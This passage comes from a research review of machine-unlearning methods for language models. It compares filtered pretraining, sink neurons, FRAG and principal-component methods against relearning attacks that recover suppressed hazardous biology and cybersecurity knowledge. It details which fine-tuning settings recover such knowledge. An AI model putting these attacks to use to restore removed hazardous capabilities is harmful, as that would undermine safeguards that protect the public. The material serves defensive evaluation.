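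They also tried TAR but found no settings that left the model reasonably capable. They expect TAR would also have failed to withstand the attacks, but this is a guess, and failing to find usable settings is little evidence about what knowledge the model still stores.

### Filtered pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built reference models of a more realistic size. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological weapons. To identify these documents, they used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from the research papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Their strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed between 8% and 9% of all documents. The weak filter worked the same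 way for most of the training, but in the final phase it passed the suspect documents to a trained classifier, which restored about half of them.

The answer options in WMDP's multiple-choice questions can reveal the correct answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They used a second test that doesn't show the options and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. Random guessing scores about 25% on both tests.

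| Model | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the stricter test, the filtered models scored no better than guessing, and they had lost little or no general knowledge. But they still scored about 35% on the multiple-choice questions. Some hazardous text may have slipped through the filter, and a model can also reason its way to some answers or exploit remaining clues. This suggests that 25%, the score expected from guessing, is the wrong target for unlearning, because a model that lacked the knowledge would score somewhat higher. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues applied to the unfiltered model, pushed its multiple-choice score slightly below that of the filtered models. Missing knowledge alone would not explain so low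 a score, which hints that the method interferes with how the model handles biology questions.

The attack was much longer than most in this field. It made two passes over all 24,453 papers in the forget set, training each model for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens. The researchers ran it four times per model, twice on all the weights and twice with low-rank adapters. They attacked the filtered models and two versions of the unfiltered model, one defended by circuit breaking alone and the other by circuit breaking plus latent adversarial training. In the combined defence, the simulated attacker perturbed the activations at six layers and took four optimisation steps per update.

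The filtered models withstood the whole attack better than any others. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models' advantage over the post-training methods was more than an order of magnitude. Adding latent adversarial training to circuit breaking made little difference overall, although it helped against some prompt-based attacks.

When the researchers trained the models on unrelated text from Wikipedia, both versions of circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. In earlier attacks with unrelated text, the text might have taught the model something relevant. The filtered models rule that out here, because training on the same articles taught them nothing useful. The biology that came back in the other models must therefore have been in their weights already, which shows that this combination of circuit breaking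 and latent adversarial training suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because they consider it delicate and say it takes a lot of compute. They also cite outside tests in which it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities. Their final reason is that circuit breaking with latent adversarial training is algorithmically similar to TAR, apart from the form of the simulated attacker. The practical reasons are fair, but the last one is weak. The simulated attacker is the main difference between the two methods, so the failure of one does not show that the other would fail.

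### How good is the reference model?

The strong filter removed much harmless biology along with the hazardous material. In the researchers' own checks, the list of terms caught about 98% of the hazardous documents, but only around half of the documents it caught were hazardous. A model trained without that harmless biology probably learns about dangerous viruses more slowly than one that lacks only the dangerous facts, so comparison with it may set a slightly too strict standard for removal.

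The speed of first learning also depends on the attack. Under Rosati and colleagues' attack, described earlier, a filtered model from this project soon passed 60% on WMDP's biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the standard test. The attack thus raised the filtered model's score above the unfiltered model's, which can't be recovery. The filtered model must have learned new biology, better ways to answer such questions, or both. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when they attacked their filtered models by perturbing activations. Multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but scores on the stricter test did not, and the researchers suspect the models learned tricks for multiple-choice questions during the attack. Evaluators comparing an unlearned model with a reference model should therefore look for the best attack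 on each and be wary of multiple-choice scores for both.

A model that never learned the material can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers in the forget set and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Those that had also gone through circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, mostly failed to use the abstract. In this case, interfering with how a model handles a subject is more useful than removing knowledge. But every defence, including all the combinations, failed when the attackers fine-tuned the models before showing them the abstracts.

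The researchers also concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs and used roughly 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining. They think good training data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

### Knowledge in a part that can be switched off

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, prepare for unlearning during pretraining to try to avoid both retraining and later repairs. Each feed-forward layer of their models, which they call NULLs, has shared neurons that are active for every text and a larger pool of "sink" neurons. Each source of training data, such as a Wikipedia article, activates its own small random selection of sinks. In their Wikipedia model, every layer has 500 shared neurons and 8,000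 sinks, and each of about six million articles uses 100 sinks.

Training determines where each fact is stored, without anyone specifying it. When an article comes up in training, a fact that occurs only there updates both the shared neurons and the article's sinks. But the shared neurons also receive updates from every other article, which tend to overwrite the fact, while few other articles disturb the same combination of sinks. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, which leaves little training signal for the shared neurons to learn it. Facts that many articles mention end up in the shared neurons. To unlearn an article, the developer stops activating its sinks.

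To test relearning, Ghosal and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, with one set of sinks for the books, and a reference model on the web text alone. They then fine-tuned both models on part of the books and measured the loss on another part. With the Harry Potter sinks off, the first model learned at nearly the same rate as the reference model. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books with NPO relearned them within ten steps.

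The model thus relearned the material at about the same speed as a model that had never learned it, even though the knowledge was still in its weights. Ghosal and colleagues had switched the sinks off for this test without erasing them, and the fine-tuning didn't update the inactive neurons. An attacker who has the weights and knows how the model assigns its sinks could switch them back on. Relearning at that speed is therefore good evidence only about the part of the network that the attack trains.

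The developer can go further and set the weights of a source's sinks to zero, but articles share some of these neurons. In the Wikipedia model, two articles have on average 1.25 sinks per layer in common, so erasing one article's sinks would also erase about 1.25% of every other article's. At that rate, the remaining articles would have only about 28% of their sinks left after a hundred deletions. NULLs still performed about as well as an ordinary model of the same size on four general benchmarks. Switching off an article's sinks left facts from related articles intact, whereas NPO and gradient ascent damaged them. However, the developer has to define the sources before training, and the largest models had a billion parameters.

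### What the comparisons leave untested

Filtering, distillation and sinks all make models resistant, but a developer who already has a trained model can't apply them without a lot of computation. O'Brien and colleagues' filter added less than 1% to the computation used in training, but only because they were training from scratch anyway. Distillation reached full robustness only with most of the computation needed for retraining. Latent adversarial training can run on a single GPU. The comparisons show how resistant a model is when it never learned the material, and that some methods requiring little computation fall far short of that. They leave open whether an objective applied after pretraining could come closer, because nobody in these studies tested one with a comparable amount of computation.

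These studies also omit most of the relevant combinations. They compare SAM with a never-trained model only at a few hundred million parameters, latent adversarial training only together with circuit breaking, and TAR not at all. For meta-learned methods, Henderson and colleagues provide an early comparison with random weights, but on a very small model. The models that most developers use for unlearning, such as Llama 3 and Zephyr, have no publicly available version that was never trained on the hazardous texts. Teaching a model invented facts avoids this problem, but it tests the sort of shallow knowledge that Deeb and Roger found easier to remove.

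O'Brien and colleagues have released both their filtered and unfiltered models. Anyone can apply TAR or SAM to the unfiltered model, attack it with half of a set of independent facts, and test it on the other half. They can then run the same attack on the filtered model.

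## Studies of weights and internal representations

Relearning attacks show how easily knowledge comes back, but not why. Several research groups have looked for the reason by comparing a model's weights or activations before and after unlearning. If these comparisons could predict relearning, developers could check a model without running every attack they can think of. These comparisons might also help developers tell whether the knowledge is gone.

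### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain from scratch. In their main experiments, they trained models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and chose 500 of the images to unlearn. They trained a reference model on the other 49,500.

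With typical images, the unlearned and reference models behaved alike, probably because a model that has seen thousands of other airplanes recognises an ordinary one anyway. With atypical images, the reference model and many of the unlearned models classified about 50% correctly. But when the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models on the retain set alone, their accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%, while the reference model's stayed at 50%. The retain set contained none of the forgotten images, so the unlearned models must have kept what they had learned from them.

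Two properties of the weights predicted which models would resist. The first is the Euclidean distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θ_u. The second is linear mode connectivity, which describes the loss along the straight line between the two models:

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ₀ + t · θ_u, with t running from 0 to 1

The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss at θ(t) exceeds a straight line between the losses at the two ends. If there is no barrier, fine-tuning can move the weights back toward their original values without passing through a region of high loss.

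Removing knowledge should move a model's weights further than suppressing it does. In the toy model with a shared gate, closing the gate moves the weights a distance of 1, while setting all hundred strengths to zero moves them a distance of 10. But a large distance doesn't show that knowledge was removed, because a model's weights can move a long way without the model losing any particular fact.

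Siddiqui and colleagues also tested whether distance causes resistance, which a correlation across existing methods can't show. They added terms to the unlearning objective that push the weights away from their original values, and the resulting models resisted relearning much better than models from methods that act only on outputs or representations. Increasing the distance evidently helped in these small classifiers, although Rosati and colleagues had doubted that a defender could gain much from it. When Siddiqui and colleagues ran TAR as a second phase after each of three unlearning methods in the same setting, it added no resistance, but an image classifier is very different from the language models TAR was designed for.

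### Which weights moved

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested the distance measure on language models and found that random noise can move the weights far while removing little knowledge. They added noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. This moved the weights a distance of 404, nearly as far as the researchers' own unlearning method did (443), but accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. An attack then failed to raise the score, which could be mistaken for resistance, but the model had lost almost no accuracy for the attack to recover.

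They therefore measure where the change falls, regardless of its size. Take a weight W_ij that connects input channel j of a layer to output i, and let f_j and r_j be the typical size of that input on forget-set and retain-set text. Two scores describe how much the weight matters for each:

F_ij = |W_ij| · f_j / r_j

R_ij = |W_ij| · r_j / f_j

If D holds the squared change that unlearning made to every weight, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) is

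FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

Suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. The first receives inputs of size 4 on forget-set text and size 1 on retain-set text, and the second receives inputs of size 1 on forget-set text and size 4 on retain-set text. An update that changes only the first weight has a FRAG of 0.94. An update of any size that changes both weights equally has a FRAG of zero.

The measure should predict relearning because the gradient on W_ij is proportional to the input on channel j. If retain-set text hardly activates that channel, fine-tuning on the retain set can hardly change the weight, so the change made by unlearning survives. This holds whether that change erased a fact or only blocked it. Chen and colleagues point out that the argument weakens once the attacker has forget-set data, which activates the channel again.

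They tested FRAG on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, using two Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. One of the five unlearning methods was their own, forget-retain pruning (FRP), which sets weights to zero if they matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. They attacked each model by training it on the forget and retain sets together. They measured recovery by extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word.

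The table shows rank correlations between each measure and the rise in extraction strength under attack, across 30 models that had kept their general ability. A value of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery.

| Model size | Distance | FRAG | Distance, without FRP | FRAG, without FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −0.56 | −0.92 | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion | −0.17 | −0.72 | +0.13 | −0.71 |
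| Both | −0.36 | −0.78 | −0.10 | −0.74 |

FRAG clearly did better than distance, but the 30 models came from only five methods, so they are not independent tests. Two of the methods prune the model by setting selected weights to zero, and their average scores are at least about a hundred times higher than those of the other methods. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect a single difference between pruning and ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks the fine-tuning methods only coarsely. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, for example, RMU had a higher average score than NPO but regained more extraction strength under attack (0.70 versus 0.20).

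The result also depends on how FRAG measures a weight's importance. Using squared gradients instead of activations changed the correlation for the smaller models from −0.92 to +0.57. Linear mode connectivity was almost useless on TOFU because the barrier was zero for 42 of the 46 models tested, including models that differed widely in resistance.

FRP provides evidence from an intervention. In one comparison, FRP and the other pruning method moved the weights almost equally far (123 and 120), but the attack regained 0.05 of extraction strength against FRP and 0.14 against the other method. Distance can't explain that difference. Lost general ability might explain part of it, since the model's utility score was 0.37 after FRP and 0.50 after the other method. A comparison with RMU is cleaner because utility was similar, and the attack regained 1.9 to 4.9 times as much against RMU as against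 FRP.

FRP was less impressive on hazardous knowledge. It lowered Qwen's cybersecurity score only to 42.9%, far above guessing, and cost 12 points on MMLU.

### Attacks that can't tell models apart

Chen and colleagues also varied the attack on the 1-billion-parameter model and included a reference model trained only on the retain set. Unlike the reference models in the previous section, which were pretrained without the material, this one lacks only facts that fine-tuning would have added. The table gives extraction strength after attacks that trained on the forget and retain sets together, for one epoch unless stated otherwise.

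| Attack | Reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| AdamW, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| AdamW, 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| AdamW, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| AdamW, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| AdamW, 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| SGD, 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
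| Adagrad, 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |
| AdamW, 1 × 10⁻⁵, 5 epochs | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| AdamW, 1 × 10⁻⁵, 10 epochs | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) recovered almost nothing from any model, so an evaluator who tried only SGD could have reported that all three methods resist relearning. But Adagrad at the same learning rate brought RMU to 0.597. With AdamW, the lowest learning rate recovered little, and the highest damaged every model's general ability.

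Chen and colleagues propose excluding any setting in which no method's extraction strength rises by at least 0.10, because it can't be used to judge robustness. In each of the eight remaining settings, FRP has the lowest extraction strength of the three unlearning methods.

The rule works only if the comparison includes a model that researchers already know to be fragile, here the RMU model. Without that comparison, a developer who attacks a new defence and recovers nothing can't tell whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak.

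The choice of attack data can mislead in the same way. The RMU model stayed at about 0.04 when the attacker trained on only the retain set or only the forget set, but reached 0.461 when the attacker trained on both. This may be partly because one epoch on the small forget set takes only about 50 steps.

Comparison with the reference model gives an estimate of the relative cost of relearning, defined in the previous section. FRP and the reference model started at almost the same level. FRP reached 0.120 after one epoch, and interpolation between the published results suggests that the reference model needed about 4.6 epochs to reach that level, so the relative cost is about 0.2. For the level FRP reached after five epochs, it is about 0.55. RMU's relative cost was below 0.1, since it regained more in one epoch than the reference model learned in ten. By this measure, FRP comes closer to removal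 than RMU, but its weights still hold much that helps an attacker.

### Strong and weak directions in the activations

FRAG compares individual weights, whereas Xiao and colleagues use principal component analysis to study directions in a model's activations. This technique finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first few directions, called the dominant components, account for most of the variation on forget-set text, and many minor components account for the rest.

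Unlearning shifted the activations mostly along the dominant components. An attack then reversed a large share of those shifts, often over 90%, but a much smaller share of the shifts along minor components. The pattern was similar for every forget loss tested.

Their theory explains this with a simplified, nearly linear model of training. If σ_k is the typical variation along component k, unlearning shifts the activations along it by an amount roughly proportional to σ_k. The share of this shift that an attack of T steps reverses is about

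1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

where c is a constant.

In a simplified example, activations have only two directions. The first reflects the general topic and has σ = 10, and the second distinguishes one virus from another and has σ = 1. Ordinary unlearning might shift the activations by 10 units along the first direction and 1 along the second. An attack that runs until c · T = 0.03 reverses 95% of the first shift but only 3% of the second. It undoes 9.5 of the 11 units in total, so the model works almost as it did before unlearning. If the defender had made the whole 11-unit shift along the second direction, the same attack would have undone only about 0.3 units. Reversing 95% of that shift would take 100 times as many steps.

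On this account, relearning reverses changes along weak directions, only more slowly, so the knowledge is suppressed more robustly rather than removed. Xiao and colleagues also argue that a longer attack may fail. Weak directions mostly carry details of individual texts, so an attacker who trains on other facts gets inconsistent gradients that largely cancel out. This limits what the attacker can learn from those facts, whether or not the weights still store the forgotten one.

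### Keeping shared features out of the update

Sondej and Yang's method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), already used principal components for a similar purpose. CIR is based on how training updates a layer's weights. For each token, the update to a weight matrix is the product g·aᵀ, where a is the activation entering the layer and g is the gradient at its output. This update also changes the layer's output for any other input activation b, in proportion to a · b.

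Suppose two facts produce the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), where the first number is a feature they share. An update that unlearns the first fact affects the second 99% as strongly as the first (100/101). If the defender removes the shared feature from the first fact's activations before computing the update, leaving (0, 1, 0), the update no longer affects the second fact.

Nobody knows which features are irrelevant, so CIR treats the most common ones as irrelevant. Before computing the update, it removes the average and top 24 principal components from each activation, and the average and top 36 from each gradient. It recalculates these components after every pass through the forget set. *RepSelect* describes the same operation and also attributes both lost general ability and easy relearning to shared representations.

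Sondej and Yang also changed the forget loss. Circuit breaking uses a cosine-similarity loss, which training can reduce by adding a large vector in a random direction without removing the original activation. Their loss, MLP breaking, uses the dot product instead and acts on the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, where they believe the model stores most of its facts.

The researchers stopped CIR when the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the other methods a rise of 3%. After an attack on separate facts, CIR's reduction in accuracy was more than 30 times as large as that of circuit breaking. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because the attack had undone nearly all of circuit breaking's reduction and left a very small number to divide by.

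A training loss can hide knowledge without removing it. In an earlier trial, lowering the model's score for the correct token strongly prevented it from recalling hazardous answers, but the model could still recognise them in multiple-choice questions.

### Unlearning along minor components

Xiao and colleagues' own method, minor component unlearning (MCU), makes a similar change to the forget loss. It removes the average activation and the dominant components from the activations before computing the RMU or MLP-breaking loss, so that training reduces the loss mainly through changes along weak directions. CIR filters the updates the loss produces, and developers can combine the two methods.

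The table shows accuracy after the attack on held-out facts described in the first section, with the recovered share in brackets. The shares are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP breaking | 55.8% (94%) | 58.8% (85%) | 51.5% (59%) |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 52.0% (82%) | 57.5% (81%) | 49.5% (52%) |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 37.2% (45%) | 29.7% (18%) | 39.4% (19%) |
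| MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 28.5% (7%) | 31.4% (14%) | 36.9% (25%) |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6% (18%) | 26.4% (9%) | 30.9% (12%) |

MCU alone made only a modest difference. CIR accounted for most of the resistance, and adding MCU cut the remaining recovered share by roughly half or slightly more. All combinations with CIR kept MMLU within about 1.3 points of the original 65.1%.

Two controls test whether the choice of directions matters. In the first, Xiao and colleagues removed the dominant components, the same number of middling ones, or the same number of random directions. After the attack, cybersecurity accuracy was 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively, compared with 37.2% for CIR alone. Only removing the dominant components helped. Because this is an intervention, it is much better evidence for their explanation than the observation that dominant changes return.

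In the second control, they compared models with nearly equal accuracy before the attack, which Sheshadri and colleagues had not done for latent adversarial training. After the attack, accuracy was still lower with MCU than without it, at 32.6% versus 38.9% on cybersecurity and 25.4% versus 29.6% on biology. But the models with MCU had trained for more than twice as many steps on cybersecurity and 50% more on biology, so longer unlearning may explain part of the gain. The held-out sets are also small, with about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions.

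Xiao and colleagues then tried an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations. They call this threat strictly stronger than ordinary relearning. On biology, it raised accuracy slightly more, to 28.0% with both CIR and MCU. On cybersecurity, it raised accuracy less, to 28.7% versus 31.6% for ordinary relearning, so resisting it there is little evidence of robustness.

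The comparison also included SAM, which Fan and colleagues use to flatten the forget loss. Combined with NPO, as in their main experiments, SAM gave almost no protection. The attack recovered about 100% of the lost cybersecurity accuracy with or without SAM. On biology, it recovered 94% with SAM and 107% without. The attack ran for 100 epochs on WMDP, compared with one epoch in Fan and colleagues' test, so the result is consistent with SAM's benefit fading as the attack continues.

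On top of CIR, SAM's results varied much more. It beat MCU on cybersecurity, but on Years it slightly increased CIR's recovered share, although it lowered accuracy after the attack. Added to RMU and CIR, it cut biology accuracy after the attack from 47.6% to 33.0%, but MMLU fell from 63.7% to 57.2%. Xiao and colleagues are right that SAM helps inconsistently, but their results don't support treating it as uniformly weak. The results for MLP breaking with SAM and no CIR are identical for cybersecurity and Years, probably because of a copying error.

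None of this establishes whether the best combination removes the facts. Deeb and Roger recognised that a test on held-out facts can miss suppression that works separately for each fact. A method that concentrates its changes in directions specific to each text might cause this kind of suppression.

### Building several barriers on purpose

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, try to create separate suppressing mechanisms. They suspect that ordinary unlearning adds a single "inhibitor" that blocks the whole forget set, like the shared gate in the toy model. Training on any part of the set would then disable the inhibitor for the whole set.

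Their method divides the forget set into parts, or folds, and unlearns them in stages. With three folds, A, B and C, it works as follows:

1. Unlearn A while retaining B, C and the ordinary retain set.
2. Unlearn A and B while retaining C and the retain set.
3. Unlearn A, B and C while retaining only the retain set.

The first stage must find an inhibitor that blocks only A, because the model still has to answer questions about B and C. The later stages add inhibitors that may cover several folds. An attacker who trains on B should disable the inhibitors that affect B but leave the first one in place, so A stays blocked. An attacker who trains on A has to disable every inhibitor that affects A, which may unblock B and C too.

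Qian and colleagues first tried this with two folds, A and B, on a 145-weight logistic regression that separates clusters of points in a plane from a uniform background. Relearning B raised accuracy on A from 0.02 to 0.93 after ordinary unlearning, but only from 0.01 to 0.30 after layered unlearning. Layered unlearning did not limit recovery in the other direction. Relearning A raised accuracy on B from 0.01 to 0.96 according to the paper's table, a rise of 0.95, although its text gives the rise as 0.91.

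A second experiment used a one-layer transformer that predicts sequences of three symbols. The barrier worked both ways, and relearning one fold raised accuracy on the other by about 0.2 instead of more than 0.4. The researchers then moved parts of the layered model into the ordinarily unlearned one, and the attention weights alone transferred nearly all of the resistance. The researchers could therefore locate the mechanism by intervention in this small model, but the inhibitors remain a hypothesis in the larger models.

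In the language-model experiments, Qian and colleagues applied three-fold layering to Zephyr with RMU and with SimNPO, a simplified relative of NPO. They attacked the model with either multiple-choice questions or plain text from one fold and tested it on the others. The table shows some results for RMU on WMDP.

| Attacker trains on | Test on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
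|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| A | B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

After an attack with questions from C, the model scored 26% on A, almost exactly the score for guessing, but plain text from B brought the score to 44%. Unless that text happened to contain the answers, much of the knowledge was still in the weights, and the method had only made it harder to relearn from C's questions. An evaluator who used only those questions might have concluded that the model no longer knew the material.

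The asymmetry also helps the attacker, since text from A restored more of B and C after layered RMU than after ordinary RMU. Averaged over all six pairs of folds, layering RMU lowered accuracy after question attacks from 42.5% to 38.5%, but accuracy after text attacks only from 47.3% to 46.5%. Layering SimNPO lowered average accuracy after text attacks more, from 50.5% to 41.7%.
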